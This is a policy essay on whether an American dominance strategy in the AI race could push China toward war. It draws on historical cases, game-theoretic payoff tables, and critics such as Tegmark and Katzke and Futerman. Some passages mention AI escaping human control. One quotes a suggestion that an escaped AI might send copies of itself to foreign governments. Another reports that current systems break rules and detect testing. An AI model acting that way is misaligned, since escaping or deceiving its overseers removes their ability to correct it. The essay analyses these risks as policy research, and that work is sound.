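Ferguson thinks the world is entering a period like the one between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He calls the analogy imperfect, but it is probably the closest one available. The United States had a new and frightening weapon, the Soviet Union was racing to catch up, and the United States offered terms while it was ahead.

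Bernard Baruch presented the American terms to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines onwards. It would send inspectors into every country, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the system was working.

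The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan, so that all countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months before discussing controls. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after destroying them. Aschenbrenner's offer would put China in a similar position.

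Stalin probably would not have accepted any plan. In August 1945, he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had obtained the American design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on August 29, 1949. About two months earlier, the CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

Its nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence than one might expect. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had no bomb. The United States had only about 50 bombs that year, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe. The historian David Holloway describes the Harmon Report, an American study of May 1949, which found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the report predicted that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet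 industry but might unify the Soviet people.

#### Why didn't the United States attack?

Some American officials wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. In December 1947, a board evaluating atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the country to rethink what counted as aggression, so that it could attack before an enemy did serious damage. Gentile reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Many officers expected the Soviet Union to launch a surprise attack once it had the bomb.

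Truman rejected preventive war. He later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the speech. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lost his post for recommending preventive war in an interview.

Gentile thinks the American ideal of not striking first helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy. Leaders may also worry about what would follow a victory. Levy, in *Preventive War*, summarises Scott Silverstone's argument that Britain decided not to attack Germany in 1936 partly because it feared an unstable and illegitimate peace.

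The debate grew more serious after the Soviet test. In "A 'Wasting Asset'", the historian Marc Trachtenberg found preventive-war thinking surprisingly widespread in and around the government. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who led the writing of the secret strategy paper NSC-68 in early 1950, thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. NSC-68 rejected preventive war and called for a large military build-up. In 1953, Eisenhower privately asked whether a duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his government later ruled this out.

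Ferguson credits Truman's administration with striking self-restraint and sees much less of it in Washington today. Restraint clearly mattered, but an attack in 1948 would also have meant a long and terrible war with no guarantee of victory, while a country with a decisive advantage in AI could expect to win. Truman's example therefore can't assure China that a future president would refuse an easy victory. Silverstone, whose argument Levy discusses, describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the first preventive war fought by a democracy.

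The United States managed one dangerous shift in power by protecting West Germany while it rearmed. According to *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of why American troops stayed in Europe, officials in the early Cold War feared that the Soviet Union would attack before West Germany could rearm. American troops stayed, West Germany rearmed from 1955 as a NATO member without its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union didn't attack. The shift took years and never threatened to disarm the Soviet Union.

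### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 is the clearest warning about cutting a rival off from something it needs. In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina and the United States froze Japanese assets. American officials then stopped oil sales to Japan by refusing to release the money to pay for them. Japan had been buying about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and its navy had enough in reserve for perhaps two years.

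Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China to end the embargo. Its leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they expected Japan to grow weaker every month it waited. The head of the navy's general staff compared Japan to a gravely ill patient whose only hope was a risky operation. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies soon afterwards.

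Suppose that, on the scale used earlier, Japan's leaders valued keeping their empire at 100, giving in at 15, and defeat at 0. They would then have preferred war even if they thought its chance of success was only slightly above 15 percent. They hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to make peace. Instead, as an essay on History News Network points out, Pearl Harbor made the Americans determined to fight a long war, which Japan's leaders had hoped to avoid.

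Historians disagree about how far the US oil embargo caused the war with Japan. Some think Japan's ambitions in China would have led to war anyway, and that the embargo mostly affected when it began. They also disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended to cut off all the oil or officials applied his order more strictly than he wanted.

Chip controls resemble the embargo on Japan because they deny a rival something it can't easily replace. But China's warships and factories can run without the latest chips, and China can make some chips of its own. Chip controls would be more dangerous if Chinese leaders came to believe, as Amodei does, that whoever has powerful AI first may be hard to catch, because they would then have a deadline for acting, as Japan did.

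Nuclear weapons would also change the choice. Japan's leaders could imagine a limited war followed by a settlement, but a Chinese attack on the United States could destroy both countries within hours. Japan's case is therefore better evidence that China might try something limited, such as a blockade, than that it would start a nuclear war. Ferguson suggests that China might begin by collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to stop it.

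### Plans to attack China's first bombs

In the early 1960s, the United States considered stopping China's rise as a nuclear power. Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing China's nuclear sites and sending in covert paramilitary teams, and American officials raised military action with Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the work by Burr and Richelson that the archive was presenting, also describes a huge intelligence effort to follow the Chinese programme.

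In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help limit China's nuclear programme. The Soviets weren't interested, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy was proposing a joint attack or just asking what they thought.

Other officials argued that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. In a study of October 1963, State Department planners recognised that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory. They thought American superiority would still limit what China could do with it, and that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

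Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Historians debate whether the question reflected a real plan or was a way to frighten China.

It did frighten China. In September, Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing's airport, and border talks began in October. But China's leaders suspected the talks might be cover for an attack. Most senior leaders left Beijing, and the armed forces went on high alert.

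The threat therefore got a weaker nuclear power to negotiate, as Aschenbrenner hopes his strategy would. It also made China disperse its leaders and prepare for war just as negotiations were starting, and pushed it towards the United States. But the Soviet Union was asking only for calm on the border, and a larger demand, such as that China give up its weapons programme, could have gone worse.

### How dangerous was 1983?

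In March 1983, President Reagan announced a plan to develop defences against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, accused the United States of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. If the defences worked, the United States might be able to attack first and stop the Soviet missiles that survived.

The Soviet Union responded to the American missile shield programme mainly with diplomacy and research. Its scientists advised that decoys and other countermeasures would be cheaper than building a similar shield. Gorbachev tried to trade deep cuts in nuclear weapons for limits on the programme, and the Reykjavik summit of 1986 broke down over this. The following year, he signed a treaty on shorter-range missiles without getting those limits. By then it was clearer that a working shield was many years away, if it was possible at all. A rival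 facing an AI breakthrough might have less time to find out how real or immediate the threat was.

Andropov had feared something like a dominance strategy even before Reagan's announcement. As head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, he told his East German counterpart in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. According to Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he thought they wanted military superiority so they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

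The KGB also led Project RYaN, an effort to detect signs of a surprise nuclear attack. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a Soviet computer model that used 40,000 military, political and economic factors to help judge whether an attack was coming. The model estimated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders mistook it for preparations for a real attack.

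#### The case that war was close

Jones and his co-editors rely mainly on a secret report that a presidential advisory board completed in 1990 after more than 75 interviews. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It found that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to their units, flown more than 36 intelligence missions and grounded most other aircraft, probably to keep them ready for combat. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) cites later documents showing that Soviet forces in Eastern Europe loaded nuclear bombs on aircraft.

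American commanders would normally have answered with an alert of their own, but Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against it. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how worried the Soviets might be.

#### The case against

Miles found little sign of panic in the archives of former Soviet allies. East German officers had read the exercise's script beforehand and knew it was a rehearsal. Their best spy at NATO saw no preparations for war, and Soviet officers thought they would recognise a real order to use nuclear weapons from NATO's radio signals. RYaN was still at an early stage.

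The timing also counts against a war scare. The Soviet-led alliance ended its alert on November 9, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, when an attack disguised as an exercise would have been most likely. Miles argues that a pre-emptive strike would have needed approval from the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body. When the Politburo met on November 15, it discussed domestic business. Miles traces much of the war-scare story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, and notes that nobody has found the alarming telegram Gordievsky remembered.

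The new documents didn't settle the argument. A month after Slate's article, Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, again rejected the idea that war had been close. Jones (2017) had pointed out in *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* that many of the Soviet military's actions and the fullest British report were still secret, so the danger could turn out to be greater than anyone knew.

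Miles has the better evidence about what Soviet leaders intended, and they were probably not close to ordering an attack. But some Soviet forces did prepare for nuclear war, and an American alert in response could have alarmed leaders who had been calm. That danger is the more useful warning for a dominance strategy, because a rival that fears "checkmate" may wait for years and still react dangerously to an exercise, and the officer on the other side might not hold back next time.

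### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the cases by three features of the side that was behind, losing ground or under threat.

| Side and period | Had nuclear weapons? | How fast did power shift? | Did the regime expect to survive? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | No | Within about two years | Yes, but not with its empire | Attacked |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Not until the end | Suddenly, then in its favour | Yes | Refused the offer and built a bomb |
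| United States, 1949–54 | Yes | Over several years | Yes | Debated preventive war and built more weapons |
| China, 1969 | A few | The threat grew within months | In doubt | Went on alert and agreed to talks |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Yes | Over many years | Yes | Raised some alerts and waited |
| Soviet Union, 1985–91 | Yes | Over many years | Until near the end | Retreated |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Yes | Over several years | No, but it expected a negotiated exit | Dismantled its bombs |
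| Iraq, 1991 | No | Within weeks | In doubt | Fought, but held back chemical weapons |

No nuclear-armed side in the table started a war, and the only side that attacked a stronger rival to escape decline had no nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that nuclear weapons make losing powers cautious. But the nuclear powers also had more time or more hope of surviving than a cornered rival would have, so the table can't show which of these differences kept the peace.

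Five of the cases involve a nuclear-armed side, and none ended in nuclear war. If the risk had been 30 percent each time, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all five would have been 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so this record can't rule out a high risk. The cases also aren't independent, since most come from the Cold War and two involve the same government within a decade. The record also has survivorship bias, because a nuclear war in 1969 or 1983 might have left few people to study it.

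There are so few cases that one new archive can change the overall conclusion, which is partly why Miles thinks the argument over 1983 matters. Gavin's *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019) warns that good historians pay attention to uncertainty and context, while policymakers want general lessons. The cases can show that it is possible for a nuclear superpower to accept decline and for leaders to choose a war they expect to lose, but not how likely either outcome would be with China.

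No row in the table combines a nuclear arsenal, a loss of power within a few years and a regime that expected its enemy to destroy it. China in 1969 comes closest. Its arsenal was small and vulnerable, and its leaders thought an attack might be weeks away. They agreed to talk, but left Beijing because they didn't trust the offer.

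## What do critics say is missing, and how do defenders reply?

Critics of dominance strategies agree that a race for superintelligence could end in disaster, but few say much about the loser's nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark worries mainly that AI will escape human control. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns of a third world war without discussing nuclear deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues do address nuclear war directly.

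Aschenbrenner and Amodei have mostly answered such criticism in general terms. Some of the sharpest replies came from readers who debated Tegmark's essay online.

### Is it a suicide race?

Tegmark published his essay in October 2024, the same month as *Machines of Loving Grace*. His argument has three premises:

1. Companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
2. An AGI that nobody controls would probably take power from every government, including the one whose companies built it.
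3. If democracies race, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

Tegmark calls the AI contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark supports the first premise by pointing out that most safety work trains models to avoid harmful output, which is different from training them not to have harmful goals. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Several readers offered plans, but Tegmark replied that one of them lacked the kind of numerical limit on risk that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

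Experts remain divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They add that some current systems knowingly break rules, and that the most advanced ones can often tell when someone is testing them.

Defenders usually accept that AI could escape control, but some deny that this makes racing irrational. If China would build AGI regardless, they argue, American restraint would not remove the danger and would let China get AGI first.

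Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, both sides holding back at 80, losing to a rival that controls its AI at 20, and an AI escaping control at 0. If the country races, its rival races too, and each has an even chance of winning. The table shows how likely the rival must be to copy the country's restraint for restraint to be the better choice.

| Chance that AI escapes control | Value of racing | Value of holding back alone | Chance of the rival also holding back needed to justify restraint |
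|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 18 | 58% |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 29% |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 5% |

In this example, racing is three times as good as holding back alone, however dangerous AI is. Tegmark's argument therefore works only if there is some chance that China would also hold back, though a small chance is enough if AI is very likely to escape.

The figures leave out war, as Tegmark's essay largely does. If racing also carried a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, valued at 0, the 58 percent in the top row would fall to about 41 percent. Tegmark's argument would be stronger if it included the rival's arsenal.

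Tegmark thinks China would hold back because the Communist Party doesn't want a Chinese company to build something that could overthrow it. One reader replied that leaders might accept some risk of losing control if the alternative was a rival's victory. Either government could also adopt strict safety rules for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Another reader pointed out that officials who expected to study AGI safely in a sealed laboratory wouldn't see the race as suicidal. Warnings about the danger might even make them want their own AGI sooner.

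The chance of AI escaping and the likelihood of Chinese restraint are questions of fact, though nobody can answer them confidently yet. How bad it would be to lose the race is partly a question of values. *The Manhattan Trap* recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. People who hold these opposing views could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about racing.

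An escaped AI could also make a losing government more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that such an AI might send copies of itself to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. A cornered rival would fit that description.

### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the assumptions behind the case for racing. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. It argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

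The rival may attack because it would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman think it might gamble on a limited attack, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not escalate.

The leader may also lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. The AI would have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage before anyone could catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

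Finally, the few people who controlled a working superintelligence could overpower the rest of their country. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitutional tradition to prevent this, and Amodei wants courts and legislatures to help oversee autonomous weapons. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a hurried, secret project would leave time to build such safeguards. A coup would also matter to China, because whoever seized power in Washington might ignore the previous government's noninterference guarantee.

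The leader also faces the dilemma over spying described earlier: theft lets a rival keep up, but preventing theft gives it more reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways for the leader to escape:

- The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the leader has no need to race.
- The leader might hide its progress, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal.
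- The rival might think it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Of the three, the last comes closest to describing the present, when the American lead is small.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this account, including the temptation to strike first. He proposes to deter an attack with the threat of nuclear retaliation and to win by a wide margin. Other defenders can deny that China would attack. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

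The argument also depends on how long the last stage of the race takes. China might not see very fast progress coming, but if progress were slow, it could catch up before the United States gained a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. It also says that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If that's right, a rival would have less to fear from losing the race, but the leader would also gain much less by winning.

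Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind in the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. That game is closer to the situation of a cornered rival than RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which everyone played American officials. But players in a war game don't risk losing their own cities, so the result is weak evidence that a real government would do the same.

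*The Manhattan Trap* is more damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument than to Amodei's. Amodei is less sure that AI would defeat nuclear deterrents, and he could in principle aim for a smaller advantage that left China's deterrent intact. He would then have to explain how this smaller advantage would force a hostile nuclear power to stop competing.

### Could both sides choose restraint?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

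In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but the argument only works this way.) If q is the chance that the other country will hold back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

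However, the threshold is low only because holding back alone is hardly worse than a race. If superintelligence really were decisive, a country that held back alone could lose its independence. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, each country would need to be about 86 percent sure that the other was holding back. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would do better to race even if it were certain that the other was holding back.

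Katzke and Futerman illustrate the same problem with an example. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. It would stop if inspections could bring its estimate for China below 10 percent.

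Defenders and critics disagree partly about payoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such result depends on governments fearing uncontrolled AI, or war, more than they want to win. Leaders' views on this can change, for example after a frightening accident, which could turn today's prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

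### Can a country use its lead to be careful?

Defenders most often reply, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei both do, that a country with a clear lead can use part of that lead to work on safety.

Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes a lot. China would have to hold off attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either give in to pressure or lose its weapons with consequences Americans would accept. The American government would also have to care about safety, and the researchers see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The newer hotline for reporting AI incidents to China suggests some concern, but it doesn't show that the government would be willing to give up part of its lead.

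Another difficulty, raised in a comment addressed to Anthropic, is that the United States might race ahead and then discover that it can't safely go further. It would then need China's cooperation after years of trying to defeat China, so an agreement might be harder to reach than it is now. A defender could reply that the evidence of danger would also be much stronger by then, and that shared fear could bring the rivals together. Neither side has much evidence for its prediction.

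A clear lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose those risks are 20 percent and 2 percent in a close race, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 22 percent. If a clear lead halved the first risk but raised the risk of war to 8 percent, that chance would fall to about 17 percent. If it raised the risk of war to 15 percent instead, that chance would rise to about 24 percent.

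Defenders who say a close race is more dangerous therefore need to show that cornering a rival would add less risk than careful development would remove. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have written much more about the benefits of caution than about the added risk of war.

### Is American security the same as international security?

Current Affairs objects to Amodei dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. A government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries, so the magazine thinks Amodei should ask which countries are aggressive. It argues that the United States has a far worse record of attacking other countries than China does, so it can't claim to be a safer owner of powerful AI.

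The article adds that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look like aggression to the other. It also calls the word "entente" ominous, because Britain, France and Russia formed an entente before 1914. Once Europe had split into two armed blocs, a local crisis in the Balkans drew in nearly all the great powers.

Amodei partly answers the point about aggression. He fears what autocracies could do to their own people as well as to foreigners, and he thinks powerful AI would make conquest much easier. China's restraint so far is useful evidence about its intentions, but it doesn't show how China would behave with a decisive advantage. The same is true of US restraint after 1945, when victory would have been far from easy.

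This is partly a disagreement about values. Someone who thinks permanent AI-enabled dictatorship in China would be almost as bad as a world war may accept some risk of war to prevent it, but someone who thinks each country should settle its own form of government will not. Chinese leaders obviously prefer the second view.

The comparison with 1914 is weaker in one respect, because many European leaders then could imagine a short and successful war, while no sensible leader could expect that from a nuclear exchange. But German leaders in 1914 feared that by about 1917 Russia's military build-up would make it too strong to defeat, and some wanted to fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war, but it resembles the problem of a cornered rival more closely than the alliances do.

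Other critics argue that if a country tries to become the only great power, it will encourage others to unite against it. They also doubt that military superiority gives a country as much control as supporters of dominance strategies assume. For example, the United States was far stronger than the Taliban but left Afghanistan in 2021 without defeating them.

Defenders can reply that AI would allow victory with so few losses that political will would hardly matter. If they are right, the prospect of losses would restrain American leaders less, and Chinese leaders would have more reason to be afraid. Otherwise, China would have less to fear but also less reason to accept American terms.

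These critics also warn that a lead might not last. Stolen research or a new algorithm could let China catch up, especially if AI improved steadily without a sudden jump to superintelligence. Amodei replies that recursive self-improvement could make a temporary lead last. If it didn't, the preventive motive could affect the leader too, because a government that expected to lose its advantage in a year might try to force a settlement first.

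### Do these strategies create the race they describe?

Some critics think the race is partly an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was.

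Publishing the plan makes this more likely. One participant in the debate over Tegmark's essay had heard that at least five Chinese translations of *Situational Awareness* were circulating. He contrasted Aschenbrenner and Amodei with Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in a private letter instead of a newspaper article. He also complained that phrases like "robust military superiority" were specific enough to alarm rivals but left unclear how the race would end.

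Another participant replied that countries have good reasons to keep their military plans vague. A defender could add that a democracy can't spend trillions of dollars without public debate, and that Chinese officials can judge American AI by using it. The essays probably matter less than the models and data centres, but officials can't infer an owner's intentions from a data centre alone. They could see a large new data centre as a business investment, unless its builders had called for an "eternal 1991".

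Critics have a similar problem. To persuade governments to hold back, Katzke and Futerman have to show them that a race would be catastrophic. In doing so, they also tell every government that superintelligence might make its owner unbeatable, and some leaders may remember only that part.

### What would critics do instead?

Any alternative has to deal with suspected cheating as well as open cheating. If China thought the United States was secretly building superintelligence, would it have a better choice than attacking?

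#### Limits on general AI

Tegmark would allow "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. It could include medical research systems, self-driving cars and today's military AI. Companies would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. The rules would cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as its release.

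He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. Neither would gain the means to disarm the other, so he presumes mutual deterrence would continue. Because China would still have a working arsenal, it would not have to trust an American promise to leave it alone.

If China suspected the United States of cheating and thought AGI was uncontrollable, it would see the American project as suicidal and have strong reason to stop it. If China thought the project might succeed, it would probably start its own. Tool AI could also speed up cheating. A very capable programming assistant might count as a tool, but it could help a government build AGI within months of deciding to break the rules.

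Russia could be a problem even if nobody cheated. Tegmark imagines the United States and China "jointly strong-arming" countries that refuse to follow. Russia might follow, since it has no leading AI company to give up. But if it refused, the two strongest countries would be pressuring the country with the largest nuclear stockpile.

#### An agreed halt

*The Manhattan Trap* proposes a treaty that would ban superintelligence projects but leave most other AI alone. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones without learning other secrets. AI in general doesn't meet this condition, but Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects could meet it as long as they need enormous data centres, especially if governments keep those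 centres separate from military computers.

Others are less hopeful. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which includes work by Vaynman and Volpe, argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. One proposal in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available computers. One of Tegmark's readers thought that enforcing a ban would then mean inspecting secret military sites and confiscating powerful home computers, and that no government would accept this.

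Suppose each country is 90 percent sure that the other is obeying the treaty. Inspectors catch 80 percent of violations but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of cases when nobody is cheating. After an alarm, each country's confidence in the other falls to about 53 percent. The treaty would survive in Katzke and Futerman's example, where only 11 percent is needed, but one false alarm could restart the race if holding back alone meant subjugation, because 86 percent would then be needed.

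A suspicious government could also use force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants a worldwide ban, wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. That threat might work against a small country, but an air strike on China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of such a conflict may be enough to enforce a treaty. They may be right, but deterrence by sabotage relies on the same fear, and a treaty would not remove the danger of a mistaken attack.

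A halt would still give a rival more choices than Aschenbrenner's late deal. If China suspected cheating while the two countries were roughly level in AI, it could demand an inspection, threaten to leave the treaty or restart its own programme. Its nuclear weapons would still protect it in the meantime. Under the late deal, it would have little to restart and perhaps no reliable deterrent.

#### Riding out the transition

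In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States try neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. They think the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's new AI-enabled forces. They took the idea from developments that made the nuclear balance more stable during the Cold War.

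In the earlier sketch of a cornered rival, Rideout lowers p, the chance that an attack would succeed. A rival might put X, the value of letting the race continue, at 20. If the United States could recover quickly from sabotage, that rival's chance of success might fall from 30 to 10 percent, and it might decide to wait. The strategy would work even if the two countries didn't trust each other, and it involves no treaty that either could break.

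But Rideout does little to raise X. The United States could still make a breakthrough that threatened China's deterrent, without having given China any promise or right to inspect. If China suspected a secret project, it could only strengthen its own forces, spy harder or attack before American defences improved. Some of those defences might also look like preparation for an attack, as Reagan's missile shield did to Andropov.

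A rival could adopt the same strategy. If China made its submarines, launchers and command system more resilient, it would have less reason to panic about American progress. The United States would have to accept these improvements as good for stability, whereas a country seeking a decisive advantage would try to overcome each one.

#### Combining restraint with resilience

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. This could supply what Rideout lacks, because assurance would give a rival more reason to wait, and resilience would reduce what it could gain by attacking. But cheating would again be a problem, since a country could accept the assurances and secretly abandon its restraint.

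Rendall and colleagues suggest a smaller step that would require less trust. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would require no inspections, and a rival would gain little by secretly refusing to use them. It would make accidents less likely, but it would not protect a rival from a superintelligence that worked as its owner intended.
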